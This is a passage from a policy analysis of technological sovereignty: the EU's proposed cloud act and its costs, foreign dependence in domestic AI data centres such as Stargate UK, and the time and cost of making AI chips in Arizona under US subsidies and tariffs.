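To approve a country for level 3, the Commission would have to find, among other things, that the country's privacy law is adequate, that its government cannot force a provider to degrade or stop a service, and that it gives European cloud companies equal access to public contracts. The United States could hardly meet the second condition while it keeps its sanctions powers. According to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), a level 4 provider must also show that no foreign entity controls the design or maintenance of its software.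 S3NS and Bleu would presumably fail this test because they use software that Google and Microsoft develop.

The annexes include no criteria for hardware. A cloud could meet the rules on ownership, staff and data while running entirely on Nvidia chips, and the US government could still refuse to license the next delivery. The act would therefore address disclosure and suspension much more than refusal.

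None of this is law yet. Parliament and the member states' governments must first agree on a text, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*. Parliament debated the package on 16 June, according to AK Europa's *Europe advances digital sovereignty*, and now has a draft report on the cloud act. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported on 11 November that members wanted the act to give Europe greater control over essential technologies. William Fry thinks adoption is unlikely before 2027. The rules would apply a year after entering into force, so they will probably not bind anyone before 2028.

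The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reports that governments and regulated industries have begun to consider sovereignty when awarding cloud contracts. The European Central Bank chose OVHcloud for its digital euro project.

### What the rules could cost

American technology companies object mainly to the cost. *EU Cloud Sovereignty Carries Hidden €115 Billion Price Tag* (Peters, 2026) reports an estimate by ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, of €115 billion over ten years, mostly for rewriting software built for the hyperscalers' platforms. The Commission's highest estimate is €18 billion. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google, paid for the ECIPE study.

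The headline figure includes €80 billion that applies only if the Commission later extends the rules to private companies in sectors such as banking and energy, and a quarter of those companies' cloud work has to comply. The act would allow this extension but not require it. Without it, the study's estimate of the direct cost to public budgets is €33.3 billion. That is still nearly twice the Commission's figure, and a serious objection to the act as it stands.

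European telecoms operators could both benefit from sovereignty requirements and be bound by them. Their association, Connect Europe (2026), backs "ambitious but proportionate" requirements, which could bring its members public contracts. But Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* reports that the association is wary of making them mandatory for private critical operators, a group likely to include its members.

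Critics also say that the rules would protect weaker suppliers from competition. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) notes that many of the stakeholders who call the proposal discriminatory are from outside the EU. They have an obvious interest in opposing it, but a protected supplier does have less reason to cut prices or improve. This risk is greatest in AI computing, where European cloud companies are weakest. Singh and Sengupta, of the consulting firm Accenture, warn that banning foreign clouds can harm innovation and competitiveness, especially in smaller economies.

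Supporters can reply that the protection is limited, since about 70 percent of public-sector work would stay open to American companies and the bonus for European added value would count for at most 15 of 120 points in a tender. They can add that open competition has not produced strong European alternatives. *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats dependence on foreign technology as a strategic liability that a comparison of cloud prices would miss. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), by Irion and Zuzanna Warso, makes the opposite criticism, which the 70 percent figure partly supports, that the act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help a European open-source alternative grow.

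Singh and Sengupta offer a formula for how open a country should be. They assume that the benefits of openness grow ever more slowly while the risks grow in proportion to it. On a scale where 0 is isolation and 1 is full openness, the best level is

O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

Here α is the weight a government gives to sovereignty, g and k describe the benefits of openness, p is the exposure that openness brings, and λ is how much the government minds that exposure. If (1 − α)g is 0.4, λp is 0.5 and k is 10, the best level of openness is 0.7. If λ doubles, the best level falls to 0.3. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how two governments facing the same prices could reasonably choose very different cloud rules.

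The ECIPE figure of €33.3 billion over ten years works out to a cost of about €3.3 billion a year. If Europe faced a 2 percent chance each year of a major cut-off, rules that prevented all the damage would pay for themselves only if a cut-off cost at least €167 billion. At a 10 percent chance, that threshold would fall to €33 billion. The court prosecutor's lost account and the June shutdown of Anthropic's models show that cut-offs happen, but two cases are too few to tell which probability is closer to the real one.

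## How much independence does a domestic data centre buy?

A government that runs imported chips in its own data centre no longer needs a foreign cloud company to operate them, but it still relies on outside suppliers for most of what goes into the building. Some of these suppliers could shut the machines down within hours, while others could only prevent the government from replacing them as they age.

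### What stops at once and what wears out

| What the data centre needs | Who could withhold it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Grid operator, power station or fuel supplier | Everything stops once the backup runs out |
| Operators | The company whose staff run the site | Service fails within hours or days unless local staff can take over |
| Closed AI models | The foreign company that owns them | Those models stop, but the chips can run others |
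| Software updates | Nvidia and other suppliers | Installed versions mostly keep running, but subscriptions can lapse and security flaws go unrepaired |
| Spare parts | Chip and server makers, or their governments | Capacity shrinks as parts fail |
| New chips | Chip designer, foreign fab or export authority | Nothing changes at first, then the cluster falls behind |
| Finance | Lenders, the main tenant or the treasury | A planned site may never open, and a working one may have to close or be sold |

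Suppose a country loses access to both spare parts and new chips, and 5 percent of its chips fail each year. After four years, 81 percent would still work. But the world's AI compute has been growing 3.3-fold a year, and if that continued, the country's share would fall to less than a hundredth of what it was. The cutoff would hardly affect a tax office running an established model, but a laboratory trying to keep up with the leading developers would fall behind within a year or two.

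This assumes that nobody can switch the chips off from abroad. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch, but a buyer cannot easily check this claim.

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which rests on ownership and jurisdiction, from operational sovereignty, the ability to monitor, run and adapt the machines. A ministry may own every server and still lack operational sovereignty if only a foreign contractor's engineers know how to run them.

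### Three kinds of owner

Data centres described as national projects can belong to the state, to a local company or to a group built around a foreign AI developer. These are some of the main examples:

| Project | Owner or lead company | AI chips | Cost | Status | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | University, with state funding | 5,448 Nvidia | £225 million | Opened July 2025 | British researchers and start-ups |
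| JUPITER, Jülich | EU and Germany | About 24,000 Nvidia | About €500 million, including operation | Opened September 2025 | European researchers, some companies |
| EU AI gigafactories | Public-private groups | About 100,000 at each of up to five sites | €20 billion planned fund | No construction by June 2026 | European developers and researchers |
| Industrial AI Cloud, Munich | Deutsche Telekom | Up to 10,000 Nvidia | About €1 billion | Announced for early 2026 | Manufacturers and other companies |
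| Stargate UK | OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale | 8,000 at first, perhaps 31,000 later | Not disclosed | Paused April 2026 | OpenAI, for British customers |

Foreign suppliers have the least power to interrupt work on public supercomputers. Isambard-AI, the largest part of the UK's AI Research Resource, has more than twice the computing power of the recent chips on the American NAIRR list. University staff run it, and British bodies decide who may use it. Chip suppliers could not easily stop it, though they could delay its successor.

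A government can also be an unreliable owner. In August 2024 a new British government dropped plans to spend £500 million on the AI Research Resource and £800 million on a supercomputer in Edinburgh. It revived the Edinburgh project ten months later.

Europe's gigafactories would be much larger, but progress on them has been slow. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, compares them with OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in the gigafactories, and the first Nvidia chips arrived at Abilene. By December, Abilene was running about 100,000 chips, as many as one gigafactory would hold, while the Commission had yet to issue its formal call for proposals.

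Nvidia's "AI factories" often belong to telecom companies, which already have buildings, network engineers and business customers. The telecom company employs the operators, so Nvidia could not shut down a site as easily as a cloud company can suspend an account. But upgrades normally depend on Nvidia. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that sovereignty products from Nvidia, OpenAI and the hyperscalers often change how a country depends on these companies without ending that dependence. A telecom company also has to earn back its investment, so its chip-hours may be no cheaper for local researchers than a foreign cloud's.

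*OpenAI for Countries*, which began in May 2025, offers governments data centres and OpenAI's models as a joint project. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the programme's largest foreign site is in Abu Dhabi, on a campus planned to have up to 5 gigawatts of capacity and 2.5 million Nvidia chips. In such projects, the foreign company can be the operator, the main tenant and the owner of the models at once. If it leaves, the host may keep the building and chips but lose the service it wanted, and if it leaves early, the data centre may never be built.

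### What happened to Stargate UK

OpenAI, Nvidia and the British cloud company Nscale announced Stargate UK in September 2025, during President Trump's state visit. They named Cobalt Park, near Newcastle, as a site. The project would have let OpenAI serve public agencies, banks and national security customers from computers in Britain, but OpenAI said only that it would "explore" taking up to 8,000 chips in early 2026.

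On 9 April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK, promising to proceed "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" made long-term investment possible. The regulatory complaint concerned copyright. The British government had favoured letting AI developers train on protected works unless the owners opted out, but it put off a decision after musicians and publishers objected. On energy, The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) reports that industrial electricity in Britain costs more than four times as much as in the United States or Norway.

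Several people doubted that this was the whole explanation. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* found no planning applications or construction for new data-centre capacity at Cobalt Park. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of government IT, told the magazine that OpenAI was probably limiting its risks before selling shares to the public. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) also links the pause to spending cuts ahead of the listing. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, found the energy reason more believable than the regulatory one, which he called "laughable" because the rest of Europe has similar copyright disputes.

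Later reporting suggests that there was little to pause. In July the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited the site before the announcement (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). Official records contained no meeting between the local authority and either OpenAI or Nscale, according to a Chinese account of the same investigation (凤凰网, 2026, *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址*). Nscale replied that its chief commercial officer had been to the area. OpenAI repeated its April statement.

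The government had also said that the surrounding AI Growth Zone, an area with faster planning and grid connections, could attract up to £20 billion. A freedom of information request by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption showed that this was an official estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, and that no investor had committed the money, according to the blog post *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026). Ten large data centres in the region already had planning permission six months before the zone existed. EuropeanPowell advised on the group's report.

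Norway also lost OpenAI as a prospective tenant but kept the chips. OpenAI had discussed renting capacity at Nscale's campus in Narvik, which its backers marketed as Stargate Norway, but never signed. Within a week of the British pause, Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 Nvidia chips there, on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). A site with cheap power could find another tenant, but that tenant is also American, and having the chips in Narvik gives Norwegian researchers no right to use them.

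A lack of power has held up Nscale's other British project. The company planned a £2 billion data centre in Loughton, near London, with about 23,000 Nvidia chips at first and Microsoft as the main tenant. In July 2026, Pratty (2026) reported in *Nscale’s £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays* that the site's 90-megawatt grid connection would not be ready for the planned opening in 2027. By October, the connection had slipped to the 2030s and Microsoft had pulled out, Ingham (2026) reported in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*. Nscale had held talks with Bloom Energy, an American fuel-cell maker, about supplying the power, and says it is still committed to the site.

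### What makes a country worth building in

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to explain why companies choose some countries over others. It estimates what a 100-megawatt data centre full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips would be worth to a hyperscaler over 12 years, plus its remaining value at the end. The inputs are the costs of equipment, construction, electricity, maintenance and staff, along with taxes, expected revenue and the time from approval to first operation. It covers ten countries: the United States, Canada, the UK, France, Germany, Finland, the Emirates, India, South Korea and Australia.

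The American version is worth about $10 billion. These are some of the changes that would reduce its value:

| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, with 60 percent of it passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| Immediate tax deduction for equipment ends | $61 million |

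Delay is expensive because a finished site of this size earns nearly $200 million a month. Differences in wages and land prices matter much less, since chips and other computing equipment make up 70 to 80 percent of the upfront cost and sell for similar prices everywhere.

The Emirates come first, 3.5 percent ahead of the United States, and Germany comes last. Speed explains much of the ranking: a typical project takes 22 months in the Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the UK, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. A year's delay would drop the United States from second place to fifth. The baseline leaves out the war with Iran, whose forces struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March 2026. The model's long-war scenario adds a one-year delay, higher building costs and expensive insurance. In that scenario, the Emirates fall to sixth, 7.8 percent behind the United States.

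The paper concludes that electricity prices are secondary, but this may not hold for Britain. Losses in the model rise in proportion to the price of power, so paying four times the American price would cost about $1.3 billion, compared with roughly $500 million for being ten months slower than the United States. A large data centre might negotiate a better price than the industrial average, but the gap is big enough to make OpenAI's complaint about energy plausible.

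The model's revenue assumptions are more doubtful. It assumes $10 an hour for a GB200, a Blackwell product, and 70 percent utilisation. Raising revenue by 5 percent adds about 8.5 percent to the site's value, which is more than a year's delay subtracts. Chip rents have been volatile in 2026, so the dollar figures could soon be far off. The country ranking is more reliable because the model uses the same price everywhere, though lower rents would make electricity costs matter more. The timelines also leave out site selection and early permits, which may be among the slowest steps.

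If the model is broadly right, governments can do more by shortening queues than by offering money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend charging developers who ask for a grid connection, because industry insiders report that two-thirds of data-centre requests are withdrawn when applicants have to pay. They also favour faster reviews for projects that bring clean power or pay for grid upgrades. Texas connects new power stations in two to three years, compared with five to seven in much of the United States, by letting them start operating before every grid upgrade is complete. India has chosen a 20-year tax holiday for foreign operators serving customers abroad. The tax holiday could be worth over half a billion dollars to one 100-megawatt site, about as much as cutting the wait by a year, but the Indian public pays for it.

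All of this measures a site's value to its owner, so a country could rank first and still have no say over who uses the chips.

### Power, water and neighbours

New data centres can wait up to ten years for a grid connection in the Netherlands, up to seven in Germany and five to seven in the UK, according to International Energy Agency figures and local reports that Phillips-Robins and colleagues collected. In Italy and Malaysia, the wait is under three years. Requests to connect to the British grid tripled to 125 gigawatts between November 2024 and June 2025, and data centres accounted for about 75 of that. Many of these projects will never be built, but they still delay the ones behind them in the queue.

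Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own power, usually with gas turbines. This can save a year or more, but turbines are scarce too, and GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, has sold out through 2028. A country that imports both the turbines and the gas would also give two more foreign suppliers the ability to stop its data centre. Developers can also avoid the queue by building beside an existing power station. *Drax plans a £20B AI data centre at Britain’s largest power station* (Stan, 2026) describes one such plan, and France has identified four sites near power stations where it promises an almost immediate connection.

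Old government server rooms are seldom suitable for AI clusters. Cruzes puts the practical limit of air cooling at about 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack, which these clusters now commonly exceed. Those that do need liquid cooling, and often a new building.

Water use depends heavily on the cooling system. Syed and colleagues estimate that 1,024 older Nvidia chips in the Emirates would use 34.3 million litres a year with evaporative cooling. Fewer than 200 residents use that much at the country's average of over 500 litres a day each. At the chips' rate of water use, however, 5 gigawatts of computing equipment would need about 130 billion litres a year, not far below the 150 billion that the paper attributes to all of India's data centres in 2024. Immersion cooling, which submerges the electronics in a liquid that doesn't conduct electricity, would cut water use by 98 percent.

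Building at home can also raise emissions. In the same estimates, powering the 1,024 chips would emit about 14,300 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year on Bangladesh's grid, 2,000 on Kenya's and 400 on Sweden's. On emissions alone, Bangladesh would do better to rent from a Swedish data centre.

Residents near a proposed site bear the local burdens and may never use the computers. Eastern Eye's *Microsoft backed AI data centre faces opposition over power demands* reports that Loughton's town council asked Nscale for evidence that its data centre would not strain the local grid or raise bills. Data centres create few permanent jobs. Syed and colleagues cite a $300 million American investment in African data centres that created about 100 direct jobs.

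Companies and governments have started to offer something in return. In January 2026, OpenAI promised to pay for the energy infrastructure its Stargate sites need (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites*, 2026). It announced a "community compact" in November, days after the American midterm elections (Combs, *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake*, 2026). The British government is considering whether to make data centres invest in their local communities (Collins, *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities*, 2026). It does not plan to slow construction, and its growth minister calls the sites "essential infrastructure" (Chen, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*, 2026).

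### More dependence, or access that was missing?

Critics argue that a "sovereign" data centre full of American chips ties a country more closely to American suppliers. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* compares such deals with twentieth-century oil concessions in the Middle East, which gave foreign companies exclusive rights to land and challenged the host state's control of its territory. The paper calls the comparison imperfect, because oil companies came to buy a resource whereas AI companies come to sell one, but argues that the sellers may still take something of value, such as data, while the host believes it has become more independent.

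Spending on a domestic data centre adds to a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. A government with €1 billion of Nvidia equipment has trained its staff on Nvidia's software, so switching suppliers will be costly. It also has more to lose if the US government refuses the next export licence. Using AMD chips, as Finland's LUMI supercomputer does, reduces dependence on Nvidia but not on the United States.

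Defenders of these projects reply that the alternative was usually renting from the same country's companies or having no reliable access. Installed chips keep working after an export ban, and so do the open-weight models already running on them. SK Telecom trained its large South Korean model on Nvidia chips it had bought. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that a host government can tax and inspect a data centre on its soil and require the operator to work with local partners. They also expect a foreign company to be more willing to negotiate once it has sunk money into the country.

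Both sides are right about different periods. A cluster with a local owner and local staff is much harder to cut off than a rented service during the life of one set of chips, but the country depends on its chip suppliers again each time it orders replacements. The case that domestic data centres increase independence is strongest for public machines like Isambard-AI. It is weaker for a telecom company's AI factory, where local developers must pay the commercial rate, and weakest for a campus that a foreign company uses entirely for its own work.

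*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* recommends measuring how much technology a project transfers to its host. One test would be whether local staff could restart the cluster, replace failed parts from their own stock and install a new open-weight model without the supplier's help.

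## How long does it take to make AI chips at home, and what does it cost?

To stop ordering replacement chips from abroad, a country would have to make its own. The United States has made the largest attempt of any chip importer to do this with the most advanced processes, and it depends on a Taiwanese company, TSMC, for most of that effort. In May 2020 TSMC announced a $12 billion chip factory in Phoenix, Arizona, and it says the plan has since grown to $265 billion. The first factory took about four and a half years from announcement to volume production, and the second should take nearly five. TSMC still has no plant in Arizona that can turn its wafers into finished AI chips.

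### The Arizona timeline

| Project | Process | Progress | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nm | Announced May 2020; construction from 2021; first tools December 2022 | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3 nm | Announced December 2022; building finished 2025; tools going in | Second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2 nm and its successor, A16 | Construction began April 2025 | By the end of the decade |
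| Fourth fab | 2 nm and A16 | Preparatory work by July 2026 | No public date |
| Fifth fab | Not specified | Construction began 4 December 2026 | No public date |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction work in 2026 | No public date |

TSMC has both delayed and brought forward its dates for making chips in Phoenix. It first promised 4 nm or 5 nm chips from there in 2024. In 2023 it postponed them to 2025, citing a shortage of skilled workers, and then started production slightly ahead of the new date. It first planned to open the second fab in 2026, then delayed it until 2028. In January 2026 it moved the date up to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, Focus Taiwan reported. By October it was aiming for the third quarter of 2027, according to 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026), an account of TSMC's latest earnings call. That target is still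 a year later than the original one.

The later projects are much less certain. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that President Trump put the investment at $365 billion at the December ceremony, and TSMC had to clarify that the official figure was still $265 billion. NIST, the Commerce Department agency that oversees the American chip programme, says the money will pay for 12 fabs and packaging plants. But when analysts asked for a schedule for the most recent $100 billion, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said it would depend on the market.

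Arizona also gets each process years after Taiwan. TSMC has made 3 nm chips in volume in Taiwan since late 2022, so the second Arizona fab will start nearly five years behind. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company starts each new process in Taiwan because production engineers need to work closely with the research teams there. Once TSMC finishes all its announced projects, about 30 percent of its capacity at 2 nm and beyond will be in Arizona, according to city officials in Phoenix. Most of the rest will presumably be in Taiwan, where the company is building 13 more fabs and packaging plants.

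### From a finished building to saleable chips

TSMC finished the second fab's building in 2025 but doesn't expect to make chips there in volume until 2027. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) describes three stages of construction. Contractors first put up the foundation, steel frame and outer walls. They then install the power supply, the pipes and the cleanroom, a sealed hall where filtered air keeps dust off the wafers. Finally, they connect the production tools to electricity, gases and chemicals.

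According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet*, engineers must check that the cleanroom's temperature, pressure and humidity stay stable before installing any tools. Many tools then take only hours or days to install and tune, but an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, which arrives in many crates, takes months.

A fully equipped fab can't sell chips right away. Its engineers must first run test wafers through hundreds of processing steps, measure the faults and adjust the tools until enough of the chips work. Each customer must also check that its design works when made on the new line. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025) puts this stage at up to a year after the tools are installed, though the first Arizona fab took about two years from its first tools to volume production. After that,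 each wafer spends about three months or more in the fab, so a new line earns little at first while its expensive tools lose value.

TSMC can do all this relatively quickly because it copies a process that already works in Taiwan. Wei said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new process, building capacity for it and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years. A country whose own company had no leading-edge process would need all of that time or have to license the technology.

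Some of the delay in Arizona is specific to the United States. Permits take about twice as long as in Taiwan, which sets time limits for some approvals, according to Patel and colleagues. TSMC brought its regular contractors from Taiwan to work alongside American ones. It still relies heavily on engineers and materials from Asia, because most of its raw-material suppliers haven't set up in Arizona. It also has less control over local suppliers than it has over its operations in Taiwan, where it runs its own gas systems. In Arizona it buys that service from Linde, an industrial gas company. In 2025 an outage at Linde's plant sent impure gas into the fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars. The fab's quarterly profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million, though TSMC has not disclosed how much of the drop came from the outage.

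The fab has otherwise done well. In October 2024 the head of TSMC Arizona said its early yield, the share of chips that work, was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona* now describes the yields as comparable. Patel and colleagues point out that the early comparison favoured Arizona, which started with a process that Taiwan had been refining for more than two years. Arizona also made mostly small chips of about 100 square millimetres, while the Nvidia processors TSMC was making in Taiwan measured nearly 800.

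Size matters because a single defect can ruin a chip, and a larger chip is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random, the yield is

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. With one defect for every 10 square centimetres, about 90 percent of chips of 100 square millimetres would be free of defects, but only 45 percent of chips of 800. Chipmakers save many of the larger ones by switching off the faulty parts. Still, a good yield on phone processors doesn't prove that a fab can make large AI processors as well as Taiwan does.

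### What the cost estimates measure

Published figures for the extra cost of making chips in America range from less than 10 percent to several hundred percent. They differ so much mainly because they measure different things:

| Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Four to five times the cost in Taiwan | Constructing a fab |
| Less than 10 percent more | Processing one wafer, in a model of a running fab |
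| From 20 percent more to double | Various published estimates, often described as wafer costs |
| 2 to 4 percentage points | The reduction in TSMC's overall gross margin caused by its foreign fabs |

TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, gave CNBC the construction figure in July 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s $265B U.S. Bet* (2026). It presumably applies only to the building and its systems, since ASML and other toolmakers do not charge four times as much for a machine in Arizona as in Taiwan.

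The lowest estimate comes from TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025), which used a detailed model of each tool and processing step. TechInsights found that equipment makes up well over two-thirds of a wafer's cost and labour less than 2 percent, so high American wages have little effect. It attributes many of the higher estimates to people confusing the cost of starting a first fab at a new site with the cost of a wafer. TechInsights sells the model, which large chip buyers use to negotiate with suppliers.

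The construction and wafer figures are barely compatible. In an illustrative breakdown, a wafer that costs $100 to make in Taiwan includes $70 for equipment, $4 for its share of the building, $2 for labour and $24 for materials, power and everything else. If construction costs 4.5 times as much in Arizona and labour three times as much, the building's share rises to $18 and labour to $6, and the wafer costs $118. To keep the increase below 10 percent, the building would have to account for only about $1.50 of the original $100, which is possible if TSMC spreads the cost of the building over several decades. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona cost her company between 5 and 20 percent more, which is consistent with either an 18 percent increase or one below 10 percent.

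TSMC's profit forecast suggests that the early years cost a good deal more. The company expects its foreign fabs to reduce its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 points later, as they grow. That margin was 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026. If it would be 70 percent without the foreign fabs, and those fabs bring in a tenth of revenue, production costs 10 percent higher there would lower the margin by only 0.3 points. A drop of 2.5 points would require costs more than 80 percent higher.

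Much of that gap is probably the cost of starting up, when a fab has a full set of tools but makes few wafers. TSMC's forecast also covers its foreign fabs for older chips, which may earn less wherever they are. TechInsights' figure is therefore a better guide to the running cost of a mature Arizona fab, and TSMC's forecast to what the expansion costs the company over the next several years. TSMC's earlier American fab, WaferTech in Washington state, suggests that part of the gap will last. It took four years to run normally, and even then its profit margin was 20 to 25 percent lower than that of TSMC's Taiwanese fabs on identical products.

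Even at the high estimates, making AI chips at home would add little to the price buyers pay. If a wafer costs $20,000 and yields 50 large processors, the wafer cost is $400 per processor. Doubling the price of the wafer would add $400 to a chip that costs about $40,000 installed, or 1 percent. The larger burdens are the capital, the public money and the years of waiting.

### Why an Arizona wafer is not yet an AI chip

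In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer of Blackwell processors made in Arizona. The processors still needed high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. TSMC did that kind of packaging in Taiwan, so the processors had to be shipped there before anyone could use them.

Many of the chips made in Arizona aren't for AI. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the first fab in 2026, for iPhones, iPads, watches and other products, according to GeekRadar. The 2 nm chips that AMD (2026) plans to make in Arizona are general-purpose server processors, which work alongside AI chips in data centres but do not replace them.

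Amkor, an American packaging company, may be the first to close the gap. In October 2024 it agreed with TSMC to package and test chips in Arizona using TSMC's methods, including the one for joining AI processors to memory. A year later it began building a campus in Peoria, near Phoenix, and raised its planned investment to $7 billion. At that time it expected to finish the first building in mid-2027 and start production in early 2028. Wei said in the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that TSMC was applying for permits for its first Arizona packaging plant in January 2026, but the company has given no opening date.

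Packaging affects how much computing is available, as well as where it comes from. Wei said in July 2026 that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. While that lasts, extra processor wafers from Arizona can't add much to the supply of AI chips. Wei welcomed a competing packaging method because more packaging anywhere would let TSMC sell more wafers. TSMC plans to spend 10 to 20 percent of its 2026 capital budget on packaging, testing, mask making and similar work, far less than on advanced processes.

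Memory may take even longer. SK Hynix chose Indiana for a $3.9 billion plant that will stack memory dies into high-bandwidth memory. It planned to start production in the second half of 2028, using dies from South Korea. Micron is building memory fabs in Idaho and New York and also intends to package high-bandwidth memory in the United States, so it has the best chance of supplying memory made entirely there.

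If all these companies keep to their plans, the United States could make a complete AI chip around the end of the decade. It would still depend on ASML for lithography machines and on foreign suppliers for many materials.

### Grants, tax credits and a stake in Intel

The CHIPS Act set aside $39 billion in incentives for factories and $11 billion for research. TSMC won up to $5 billion in loans and up to $6.6 billion in grants, about a tenth of the $65 billion it then planned to spend in Arizona. In its August report, *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted $31.7 billion in grants to 24 companies for 49 projects. Of these, 33 make chips, 11 make materials and only nine cover assembly, testing and packaging. Some projects fall into more than one category.

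Companies receive most of the money only after reaching agreed milestones, such as finishing a building or installing equipment. By April 2026, companies other than Intel had completed 24 milestones, about half of them by the expected date and all of them by the contractual deadline. Another 125 were in progress, nine of them running later than expected. One company, which GAO does not name, got permission to finish two projects two years late so it could add a third that would open sooner.

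This is a respectable record, but the harder work remains. None of the unfinished milestones had reached its contractual deadline, and those deadlines are later than the companies' own target dates.

In August 2025 the US government took a 9.9 percent stake, then worth $8.9 billion, in Intel and cancelled the company's remaining milestones. Under the new agreement, Intel's six projects would count as complete once it had spent as much on eligible costs as its $7.865 billion award. Intel had already spent that much, so the Commerce Department declared all six complete and stopped requiring reports on the original milestones.

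By April, the government had paid out $13.1 billion, or 42 percent of the grants it had awarded, and about 60 percent of that money went to Intel. Other companies had received only about 22 percent of their grants, so the overall figure makes construction look further along than it is.

By 15 July 2026 the government's Intel shares were worth about $44.6 billion, five times their original value. But a rising share price doesn't guarantee that Intel will build the fabs, and the government has given up its power to withhold money if it doesn't. Intel first hoped to open its two planned Ohio fabs in 2025, but the schedule it announced early that year moved them to 2030 and 2031. Its newest process is doing better, with the yield rising from 65 to as much as 85 percent in one quarter of 2026, according to reports cited by TrendForce. Intel is the only American company with its own leading-edge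 process, so its success would reduce the country's dependence on TSMC in a way that another TSMC fab would not.

Tax credits may cost more than the grants. Companies can claim 35 percent of what they spend on an advanced chip plant if they start building it by the end of 2026. If $100 billion of TSMC's investment qualified, the credit would be worth $35 billion, nearly as much as all the CHIPS Act factory incentives. The deadline gives companies a strong reason to start construction early, and TSMC began its fifth fab with less than four weeks left.

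The $11 billion research programme has fared much worse. By mid-2026 the Commerce Department had spent only about 5 percent of that money, and it cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion. It cancelled or paused awards under the national programme for advanced packaging, the step that Arizona lacks. GAO recommended that the department make a detailed plan to meet its legal duties on packaging and two other parts of the programme, and the department agreed.

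### Tariffs and the deal with Taiwan

Since 15 January 2026, the United States has also charged a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced AI chips. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026) exempts chips for American data centres, public bodies, start-ups, research, repairs, and most consumer and industrial uses.

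The tariff therefore adds almost nothing to the cost of AI computing in the United States, and it gives data-centre owners almost no reason to choose chips made in Arizona. It mainly affects chips that pass through the country to foreign buyers, such as the Nvidia H200s that the Trump administration had agreed to let China buy. Importers usually get duties refunded when they re-export goods, but the order doesn't allow refunds for these chips.

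The order also sets out a possible second phase, with much wider chip tariffs and tariff reductions for companies that invest in American production. The reason it gives is that the United States fully makes only about 10 percent of the chips it needs.

In January the administration also announced a trade and investment deal with Taiwan. Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion directly in the United States, and Taiwan would support another $250 billion of investment, mainly through credit guarantees. In return, a Taiwanese chipmaker building a plant in America could import chips without paying the new chip tariffs, up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity during construction and 1.5 times once it was finished. While building a fab for 20,000 wafers a month, for example, a company could import the equivalent of 50,000 a month under the exemption. The exemption would be worth much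 more if the wider tariffs took effect.

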